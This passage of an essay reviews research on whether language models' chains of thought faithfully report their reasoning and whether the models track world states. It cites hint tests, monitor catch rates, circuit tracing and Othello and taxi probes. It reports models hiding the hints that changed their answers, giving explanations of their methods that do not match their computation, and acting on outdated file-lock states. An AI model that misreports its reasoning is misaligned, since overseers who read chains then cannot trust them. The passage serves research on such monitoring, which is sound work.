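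The blog post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* interprets this as evidence against the simple view that the question affects the answer only through the chain. But the pattern could also have influenced which arguments the model wrote, in which case the answer may still have depended on the chain.

Turpin's models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think". When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

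Young (2026), in *Lie to Me?*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights. He asked each model 498 questions, using six kinds of hint that always pointed to a wrong option, and scored the 10,276 cases in which a model switched its answer. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

Young scored the chains in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain relied on the hint to reach its answer. Separately, a program searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said", and passed the chains without any to a panel of three other language models. The two methods gave quite different results:

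| What the hint claimed | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |
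| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The phrase search gives credit for any mention of the professor, even if the chain then presents the answer as the model's own conclusion. In Young's figures, the ranking of the models changes between the two methods, although he says it is stable. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh by one method and first by the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B drops from third to ninth.

Young also searched the chains and the final answers shown to users separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. He calls this suppression, but the model may just have written a short answer when nobody had asked for its sources. Either way, users who see only the answer miss that information.

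### Why the figures differ

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

Later evidence suggests that measured faithfulness depends heavily on which model judges the chains. The forum post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes a replication on 30 models, run by an automated system at Redwood Research under a person's direction. R1's chains looked far more faithful than Chen had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, but the result was close to Chen's when the much older Claude 3 Opus judged the same text. Nobody has an independent record of R1's reasons, so we can't say which judge is right. R1 also followed wrong hints much less often than in Chen's study, and the post's author couldn't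 explain why.

Every Claude model in the replication still followed some hints, though the newer ones did so less often. This contradicts Anthropic's earlier claim that hint tests no longer worked because its recent models had stopped using hints.

Acknowledgment also varies with whether the hint is right. All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. After Young dropped questions that a model could get right on a second try, the gap was 19 points. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is probably because a right hint leads the model to a good argument for the answer, which it can give without mentioning the hint, while a wrong hint leaves it with little else to cite.

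Studies also differ in which cases they count. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek et al., 2025) includes cases in which the model keeps its right answer despite a misleading hint. These made up 67–76% of the total, and many models didn't mention the hint in them. If the hint had no effect, a chain that leaves it out hasn't misreported how the model reached its answer, though the omission still matters to someone who wants a record of everything in the prompt.

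Several companies now show only a summary of the chain. In the replication, the newest GPT-5.6 models rarely seemed to acknowledge the hints they followed, but the summaries may have omitted acknowledgements that were in the full chains. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only when the studies use the same hints, the same judge and the same kind of text, whether full chains or summaries.

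### Leaving something out

Researchers disagree about whether a chain of thought is unfaithful if it fails to mention a hint. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), think calling it unfaithful goes too far, because that assumes a network's computation could be neatly written out as a series of steps. Barez and colleagues take the opposite side in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025). They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI, and they think this trust is misplaced.

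Zaman and Srivastava are right that no chain could include everything. A person explaining why she took the bus doesn't list every fact about the timetable that she relied on. But the hints in these tests changed the model's answer. If the chain gives a full argument for (C) but omits the professor's remark, a reader will wrongly expect the model to choose (C) even without the remark. For most purposes, it is reasonable to expect a chain to include anything that decided the answer.

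### When the model needs the chain

METR's researchers argued in August 2025 that hint tests had made chains of thought look less useful than they are. The usual hints state the answer, so the model can use them without writing anything. If the model had to work out what a hint meant, its reasoning would probably appear in the chain.

To test this, researchers used maths problems with whole-number answers, which are almost impossible to guess. They kept only the problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, then added a clue. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

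METR tested two Claude models and a Qwen model this way. In 21,272 chains, the clue was too hard for the model to decipher without writing out its reasoning. Only three of those chains plausibly neither showed the working nor mentioned the clue. METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the problem and the chain, but not the clue, and decide whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the chains that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those written without one.

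These results are impressive, but METR used a relaxed standard of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it saw the numbers in a dream, then works out 16 and 23. Under METR's standard, this chain counts as faithful because it shows the calculation, even though it gives a false account of where the numbers came from. The experiment therefore supports METR's intended conclusion that a chain can contain the information a monitor needs, but it doesn't establish that the chain is an honest report.

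The conditions were also favourable, since the prompts pushed the models to use the clues. The problems with clues were also harder than those without, which may have helped o3 tell them apart. METR's researchers add that simple influences, such as flattery or an applicant's ethnicity on a CV, may leave no trace in the chain, and warn that enough reinforcement learning could eventually produce chains with no reasoning in ordinary language.

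### Tracing the computation

Another way to check a report is to compare it with what happened in the hidden states. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a more readable network, with 30 million *features*, to imitate part of Claude's computation. A feature often becomes active for something a person can name, such as Texas. They drew a separate graph for each prompt, showing which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. They then tested the graph by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself.

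One prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Similarly, when Gurnee's team later replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered that the animal had six legs. The graph also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", a shortcut that operated alongside the two-step inference. If Claude had written that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, it would have reported the inference accurately but omitted the shortcut.

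Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match how it computed the answer. It used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the total, and the other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

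That is a valid method, but the graph showed no sign of it. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and that training shaped how it adds through a separate process. Claude gave its explanation after answering, so the explanation wasn't a chain of thought.

The researchers also traced some chains. In one, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5, and when the researchers changed the suggestion, the chain led to the new number. But when Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64, and a misleading suggestion didn't change the result. So whether a model's chain is faithful can depend on whether the model can solve the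 problem.

The tracing method has serious limits. The researchers say it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The readable network doesn't reproduce Claude exactly, so each graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes Claude's attention as given, so it can't show why Claude attended to the user's suggestion. A calculation that doesn't appear in a graph may still have taken place where the method can't detect it. Swapping Texas for California is better evidence than a graph because it changed the real model's answer in the predicted way.

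### People who explain themselves

People also give sensible explanations of their choices that turn out to be wrong. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In one of their own experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The rightmost pair was by far the most popular. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that position had affected their choice.

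They also described an experiment very like a hint test, which Norman Maier had published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it moving. Many then solved the problem within a minute, but most didn't mention the moving cord when he asked how the idea had come to them. One psychology professor said he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees.

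Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general ideas about what usually causes such behaviour. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who had only heard a description of an experiment tended to give the same reasons as the participants. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 fits this account well.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon were more optimistic in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980). They argued that people's reports are usually reliable when they think aloud during a task and mention only what they are attending to. Someone multiplying 17 by 23 can say "340" and "51" as these numbers come up. Reports become unreliable when a researcher asks for causes, asks long afterwards, or asks about something the person never attended to, such as the position of the stockings.

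The findings on models follow roughly the same pattern. A model's chain tends to include a result that the next step needs in writing, as in METR's experiment, but may leave out influences on the answer that don't need to be written down. The comparison is limited because a person thinking aloud describes a memory that exists anyway, while a model's text is part of its memory. Reinforcement learning also changes how a model writes its chains, and people in think-aloud experiments have had no such training.

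### Does understanding require accurate self-report?

Some people think that a system that can't say how it reached its conclusions doesn't understand them. The best argument for this is that such a system may not know when to revise its conclusions. Suppose a doctor diagnoses an infection because of a lab result, but believes she did so because of the symptoms. If the lab withdraws the result, she will see no need to reconsider. Reasoning well therefore seems to include knowing which premises a conclusion rests on. Boghossian's taking condition also supports this view, since it is hard to see how someone could take a premise to support a conclusion without any idea that she was relying on it.

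The opposing argument is that this standard would exclude too many people. Maier's participants understood how to tie the cords together, even if they were wrong about where the idea came from. A mathematician may find a proof on a walk and understand it perfectly without knowing what prompted it. The abilities on Hills's list also concern why something is true, not why a person came to believe it. A model could correctly explain why smoke leaves a moving train and be mistaken about how it worked that out.

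A model's self-reports can also be tested. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a self-description as accurate if it agrees with how the model behaves in other cases. A tester could ask a model whether it would have given the same answer without the professor's remark, then remove the remark and see whether the answer changes. This is a good test of whether the model knows what influences it, but it can't check everything. Claude's account of carrying the 1 agrees with its correct sums even though it uses a different method, because both methods give the same totals.

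The argument against requiring accurate self-report seems stronger. Accurate self-report isn't enough for understanding either, since a model that truthfully writes "I guessed" has reported its method accurately and understood nothing. But anyone who offers a chain of thought as evidence of *how* a model reasons needs to show that the chain is faithful, or find other evidence. The doctor's case supports a different requirement, that a conclusion should change when its premises fail. A tester can check this without a self-report by withdrawing the lab result and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

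## Do the steps update a model of the world?

A chain of thought might contain the sentence "Ann moves the key from the drawer to the bag." A system that models the situation should now place the key in the bag and change its answers about the drawer, the bag and the door the key opens, while a system that only links words has just processed one more sentence containing "key", "drawer" and "bag".

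The fifth test looks for a world-model of the kind Craik described. To show that a sequence of states is about a situation as well as words, a tester needs evidence that the states correspond to states of the situation, that they change correctly when the system receives new information, and that the system uses them. A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

### A belief update with numbers

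A hypothetical machine is always in one of two hidden states, A or B. At each tick it shows a 1 or a 0. It shows 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. Then it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or switches to the other. An observer who knows these probabilities but not the starting state initially assigns state A a probability of 0.5.

1. *The machine shows 1.* The chance that it is in A and shows 1 is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. For B it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Belief in A rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.55 = 0.73.
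2. *The machine may switch.* It is now in A if it was there and stayed, or was in B and moved. Belief in A falls to (0.73 × 0.9) + (0.27 × 0.1) = 0.68.
3. *The machine shows 0.* This has probability 0.2 in A and 0.7 in B, so the two products are 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.136 and 0.32 × 0.7 = 0.224. Belief in A falls to 0.136 ÷ 0.36 = 0.38.

If the machine had shown 0 first and then 1, the same arithmetic would give 0.51. A system that only counted the symbols would be in the same state after either history, so it would predict less accurately. The belief state preserves differences in order only when they affect predictions.

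### Belief states in small networks

A machine with hidden states and visible symbols is a *hidden Markov model*. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers to predict the next symbol from machines of this kind, then looked for the belief states in the networks' hidden states. (The "residual stream" is the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.) The correct update after a symbol x is

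η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the list of current probabilities, one for each hidden state. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table giving the probability that the machine, starting in one state, shows x and moves to another. The denominator is the sum of the results, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. For the machine above, this formula does the first two steps at once and gives 0.68.

Their main example had three hidden states and three symbols. Any belief about three states is a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners and complete ignorance in the middle. The theory gives the exact point for every sequence of symbols, and these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The network received only the symbols, but when Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from its 64-number activations to the correct beliefs, the mapped points reproduced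 the fractal.

A regression can sometimes find a pattern that isn't there, so they fitted the map on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest, where it still worked. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each hidden state was paired with the belief for some other sequence, the points collapsed into the middle of the triangle.

Another machine produced two random bits and then a third that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 if they matched. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. The network's hidden states distinguished cases that had the same next-symbol prediction but different implications for later symbols. Distances between hidden states closely matched distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). The researchers had to combine the hidden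 states from all layers to find the pattern.

These results are good evidence of correspondence, but Shai and colleagues say that they did not test whether the networks carry out the update itself. Their machines also had only three to five hidden states.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how the update happens. The formula processes symbols one at a time, while attention processes all the earlier ones at once. They found that attention approximates the update by adding a separate correction for each symbol, with older symbols counting for less. For the machine above, this method starts at 0.5, adds 0.18 for the 1 and subtracts 0.28 for the more recent 0, giving 0.40, close to the exact 0.38. In their networks, the rest of the layer then produced hidden states that closely matched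 the exact beliefs. So a network can represent the right belief at every symbol without computing it from the previous belief.

### Belief states in larger models

Those networks had trained only on the output of one machine. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six pretrained language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, long strings of letters such as "F Q V F Q" generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The weights stayed fixed, so the models had to learn the pattern from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states well, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

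Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief in the hidden states with a different one at the last ten letters, and the model's predictions moved towards what the new belief implied. Putting in a random belief did not move the predictions towards that target. This is evidence that the model uses the belief, but it is weaker than it looks, because a belief state already contains a prediction of the next symbol, and the intervention could have worked by changing that prediction alone. They acknowledge this, and they had picked processes that the models could predict well.

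A situation usually has several parts. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on two machines that respond to each other's symbols. The networks kept a separate belief about each machine. When the researchers replaced one belief and left the other alone, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to the ideal one for the new pair of beliefs, though this worked less well for some other pairs of machines. Keeping beliefs separate also takes fewer numbers. If we ignore the symbols they exchange, two machines with three states each have nine joint states, so a joint belief takes eight numbers (the ninth follows because the probabilities sum to 1), while two separate beliefs take four in total.

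None of this research involves ordinary prose. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) raises this objection to the whole line of work, noting that a network that can track beliefs in a toy language may not do so in a real one, and that nobody can write English down as a set of Markov models. For a chain about Ann's key, belief-state geometry is therefore a promising hypothesis with little direct support.

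### Othello

In a board game where both players see everything, the belief state is simply the board. Othello is a useful case because the board is hard to work out from the moves. Players put black or white discs on an 8 × 8 grid, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in one game.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, each written as a list of squares. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the training data left out every game with one of the four possible opening moves.

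They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% in the seventh layer, compared with around 26% on an untrained network.

Beckmann and Queloz explain the finding with a story in which a bird overhears a game and calls out legal moves. Outside the window, the players find a grid of two kinds of seed that matches their board exactly. But the bird might have laid out the seeds and never looked at them. The obvious test is to swap a seed and see whether the bird's next call changes.

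Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden state until the probe reported one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue. Changing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers drew on information about the old board, so the researchers repeated the change in each layer up to the last. The network's predictions then shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) concludes from this that one layer may be enough to read a world model, but that several may be needed to control it.

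*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the doubt that the complex probes might have computed the board state themselves, rather than reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that linear probes succeed if the labels are "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". They could also change the predicted moves by adding a simple vector to the hidden states. The earlier linear probes had failed because they used the wrong categories, and other probes that find nothing may fail for the same reason.

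According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves, and it also represents which discs the latest move has flipped. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all of them learned the board's layout. Those models had special training on the game, so we can't conclude that an ordinary chatbot keeps a board in its hidden states when given a list of moves.

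### Tracking permutations

The cup-swapping problem also has an exact state. In "(How) Do Language Models Track State?" (2025), Belinda Li, Carl Guo and Jacob Andreas found two mechanisms that language models use to solve such problems without writing steps. One is the shortcut of combining neighbouring swaps and then combining the results. The other first rules out half the arrangements by checking whether the number of swaps is odd or even, then uses the shortcut to choose among the rest.

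One mechanism was more robust than the other, and an extra training task could steer a model towards either. Neither mechanism computes the arrangement after the fifth swap by applying that swap to the arrangement after the fourth, as a written chain that lists every arrangement does. The same model can therefore reach a correct state by one method in its written chain and by a different method in its hidden states.

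### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The Othello network nearly always chose legal moves, but a high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence that a program models the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

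They propose two better tests:

- *Merging.* If two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. A taxi that goes east and then north may reach the same corner as one that goes north and then east.
- *Separating.* If two histories lead to different states, some continuation should be possible after one and impossible after the other. Two taxis on different corners may both be able to drive north for three blocks, and differ only at the fourth, where one of them meets a one-way street.

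In the second case, a tester who checks only the next turn will see no difference. Vafa and colleagues therefore look for the shortest continuations that distinguish two states, then measure how many of those continuations the model gets right and how many false differences it adds.

The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions based on real taxi rides in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. The models did extremely well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn was legal, they usually found the shortest route, and a probe could apparently read the taxi's current position from the hidden states. But the models did badly on merging and separating. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they forced the models to take detours, route planning broke down.

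The detours are the most important part of this result, because someone who knows a city can find a way round a closed street. A distorted map alone wouldn't show that the models lack this knowledge, since a driver can know the city and still have odd ideas about streets she never uses. The models could apparently keep track of a taxi on familiar kinds of route without having a map that was coherent elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues found similar incoherence in models of Othello and of logic puzzles, so the success of the Othello interventions doesn't mean that the represented board is right in every respect.

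### Orbits without gravity

In "What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (2025), Keyon Vafa and three colleagues tested a transformer on planets. It had trained on simulated orbits and could predict accurately where a planet would go next. According to Newton, those orbits result from a force between each planet and its sun:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model a little further to predict this force, reasoning that a model that had already learned Newtonian mechanics would pick up the task easily and apply it to new cases. The model did poorly. They then searched for the formula that best described the forces it predicted. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

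The model may still have had a world-model. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately without the law of gravity, decades before Newton explained them. In the formula next state = f(current state, new input), the taxi tests mainly check whether the model has the right states, while the orbit test checks whether its f is the one simple law behind many different cases. A model might represent positions and speeds correctly but update them with a collection of local rules. That would be enough to predict familiar orbits, but not for principled understanding as Beckmann and Queloz define it.

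### Does writing a step change the represented situation?

The Othello and taxi models were given descriptions of events and were not asked to write out their reasoning. In a chain of thought, the new information comes from sentences the model itself writes. A sentence such as "so the key is in the bag" might change the model's representation of the situation, or it might serve as a note that the model retrieves when asked about the key. The model would give the right answer in either case.

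The experiment closest to this question is in *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026). Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each managed a set of files that could be locked or unlocked. The model had to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. Occasionally a message said that a file's lock status had changed, without giving the new status. The model could always work it out from the full history in its prompt by combining the first value with the later changes.

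With reasoning, about 2% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file were aimed at a locked one, compared with 22.8% without it. Most of this improvement came from reasoning written just before the action and remained when the researchers deleted all the earlier reasoning.

They also asked the model directly whether each file was locked, and compared the probabilities it gave to "locked" and "unlocked". They scored these answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

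| Files | Model | No reasoning | Own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock unchanged since its last stated value | Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Last stated value now out of date | Qwen3-8B | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to repeat the outdated value, so its score of 0.28 was worse than chance. Writing the steps largely corrected this. For Qwen3.5-9B, writing the steps made no difference to its answers about outdated values but made its actions safer.

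The steps also strongly affected what the models did. The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the reasoning within each pair. When given the reasoning for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, about as often as when the file really was unlocked (45). Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed altered the decision in at most two pairs.

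When the researchers edited only the sentences about the lock, the models' answers about the lock shifted, but the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The action seems to have followed the plan in the text ("next I should archive this file") more than the stated fact. This complicates the earlier impression that the text updates a representation of the situation, which then guides the action. If each model had used a single representation of the lock for both answers and actions, the edit should have affected both.

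Old notes can also lead a model to act on a situation that no longer exists. In 75 cases, a model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and was then told that the lock had changed. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the newly locked file 31 times with its notes in view and 10 times without them. When it had its notes and also reasoned afresh, it still moved the file 21 times.

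I think the evidence supports no answer stronger than "partly", because the question about the lock can't separate a changed representation from a note. After the model has written "beta.log is locked", it can answer by repeating the sentence. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to probe the hidden states before and after each step for the state of the situation itself. Other work on hidden states along the chain has mostly looked for other things. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe can tell roughly how far through its reasoning a model is, though less well in long chains. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that hidden states can indicate whether an answer will be correct before the model writes it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*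 (2026) describes a finding that moving hidden states from a chain into another run can sometimes recover the right answer, even when the chain itself ended in a wrong one. All of these results could hold whether or not the model's steps update a representation of where the key is.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

The file experiment also gives an unusually clear example of a model not using information it has. When acting without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete locked log files 112 times. In 106 of those cases, the last stated value was "locked" and nothing had changed since. The model's answers about these files were nearly perfect, so anyone who had tested only its answers would have expected it to leave them alone.

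Supplying the facts didn't solve the problem either. When Mouseli and Moayedi put a correct table of every lock right before the command, the model answered every question about the locks correctly, but 32% of its attempts still targeted locked files. The figure was 6% when the model's own reasoning was in the same place. Knowing the state of the locks was evidently a separate task from working out what to do about it.

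A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with a world-model. In the same experiment, probes on Qwen3-8B's hidden states identified the locks correctly 79% of the time (averaged over locked and unlocked files). A classifier given only which words occurred in the prompt was correct 77% of the time, so most of what the probes found could have come from the words alone.

Interventions can show that a model uses a representation, but only for the output that the researchers measured. When Mouseli and Moayedi copied hidden states from the locked version of a history into the unlocked version, the model's answer about the lock depended mostly on hidden states at the question, while its action depended more on those in the rest of the history. *MetaOthello* (2026) makes a similar point about models that learn more than one version of Othello. Such a model can have two representations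 of the board that look alike but use them differently.

### Running the test

A tester could check whether a system tracks a changing situation by giving it a story about a coin in one of five boxes. The coin starts in box 1, moves two boxes to the right, then moves one to the left. The final position isn't stated in the story, so the system can't copy the answer, box 2, from the text.

1. Generate several hundred such stories, and use a program to find the coin's true position after each move.
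2. Train a linear probe to read the position from hidden states on some of the stories, and test it on the rest. Compare it with a classifier that sees only the words.
3. Have the model write one step per move, and apply the probe before each step begins and after it ends.
4. Replace some steps with false ones, some with paraphrases and some with irrelevant sentences.
5. Leave the text alone and change the position in the hidden states. Then ask where the coin is, which boxes are empty and which box to open.
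6. Include pairs of stories that reach the same box by different moves, and pairs that reach different boxes by similar ones.

Suppose the probe reads "box 3" after the first step. If it already reads "box 2" before the model begins the second step, the model had worked out the move and the step only recorded it. This reading has to be taken before the step begins, because the model must compute "2" before writing it in either case. If the reading changes from 3 to 2 while the model writes the step, and stays there, writing the step probably changed the model's representation of the situation. If the probe still reads "box 3" afterwards but later steps correctly start from box 2, the model may be relying on the written text rather than an updated representation, or the probe may be targeting the wrong feature, as the first linear probes did in Othello.

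The false steps and the changed hidden states test whether the model uses what it represents. If a false step puts the coin in box 4, a model that relies on its steps should answer that box 2 is empty and open box 4. If changing the hidden state alone has the same effects on all three questions, the model probably uses one representation of the coin to answer them all. If it changes only the answer to "Where is the coin?", the tester has found a representation of that answer but has not yet shown that the model represents the situation.

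### LeCun's objection

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has long argued that language models lack the world model that intelligence needs, and "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022) sets out his alternative. He argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and that a young child takes in an enormous amount of information through her eyes before she can read. He also thinks an intelligent system should predict the consequences of several possible actions and compare them before it acts, as Craik's animal does. Its predictions should be abstract, leaving out unpredictable detail such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. In his view, a system that only produces the next token doesn't compare possible actions in this way or make such abstract predictions.

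He has also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks quickly as n grows. This is his weakest argument. It assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one, but reasoning models often notice and correct errors that researchers have planted in their chains. They have also produced proofs many pages long.

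The Othello results answer a strong version of the argument from data, the claim that a system can't learn about a world from sequences of symbols, because the network recovered a board it never saw. But Othello moves completely determine the board, whereas a written recipe doesn't determine how dough feels when it is ready. Many current models also train on images, which narrows this gap, though LeCun would say that adding images to a token predictor doesn't give it the abstract predictions he has in mind.

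The evidence on planning is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, its hidden states often contained a word for the rhyme before it began the second line, and that changing this word changed the line. This is a modest kind of planning. A chain of thought can go further and compare several courses of action in words. The coin test would have to establish, in each case, whether it then runs a world-model or only produces the sort of text that people write when they make plans.

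Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee, in *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*, argue that a world-model has to guide action and be corrected by the results, quickly enough to matter. They doubt that language models can develop the kind of world-model behind flexible general intelligence without a sufficiently rich physical or virtual body. This view follows from their theory of consciousness, and they report no experiment that tests it on language models. Since they allow for virtual bodies, and an AI agent that manages files already acts and receives results, the disagreement may come down to how rich such an environment has to be. The theory as they state it gives no threshold.

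LeCun's position is strongest if he means that predicting sequences well doesn't guarantee a coherent model of what produced them, which the taxi and orbit experiments both support. They don't support the claim that language models have no world models at all. That claim is hard to reconcile with a network that changes which moves it predicts are legal when someone flips a disc in its internal representation of the board.

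## Does the reasoning carry over to changed problems?

The taxi models planned good routes until researchers forced them to take detours. By contrast, someone who understands why an answer is right can usually work out what it would be if the reasons were different, an ability Hills requires for understanding. The sixth test is therefore to change a problem and check whether the answer changes exactly when it should.

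### Four changes to one problem

Here is a small problem to start from. Mia has 12 tokens. She pays 2 tokens at each stall with a red flag and wins 3 at each stall with a green flag. She visits a red stall, a green stall and another red stall. How many tokens does she have now?

The answer is 12 − 2 + 3 − 2 = 11. A tester can change the problem in four ways:

| Change | New version | Right answer | Telling wrong answer |
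|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Omar starts with 20 shells, pays 4 at red stalls and wins 5 at green ones | 17 | 11 |
| Irrelevant fact | Three of Mia's tokens are scratched | 11 | 8 |
| Reversed rule | Mia wins 3 at red stalls and pays 2 at green ones | 16 | 11 |
| Longer problem | Mia goes on to a green, a green and a red stall | 15 | 11 |

A model that answers 8 has probably subtracted the scratched tokens just because the problem mentions them. If it answers 11 to the reversed version, it may be solving the familiar version instead. Reversing the rule is usually the most informative change, because it changes the answer while leaving the text almost the same.

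With more problems, the procedure is:

1. Choose about 100 problems that the model answers correctly, and use a program to work out the answers to the four variants of each.
2. Keep the new numbers about as large as the old ones, so that harder arithmetic doesn't look like a failure to carry the reasoning over.
3. Ask every version several times, and include a version of the original in different words as a control.
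4. Count two kinds of error separately: answers that change when they should stay the same, and answers that stay the same when they should change.

A model that always repeats the original answer gets every irrelevant-fact version right and every reversed-rule version wrong, while a model that reacts to any new detail may do the opposite. A single total can hide this difference. The tester also has to choose irrelevant facts carefully. School problems rarely include unneeded numbers, so a sensible reader might decide that scratched tokens shouldn't be counted. Giving the same versions to a few people would show whether the wording is at fault.

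### School maths with new numbers

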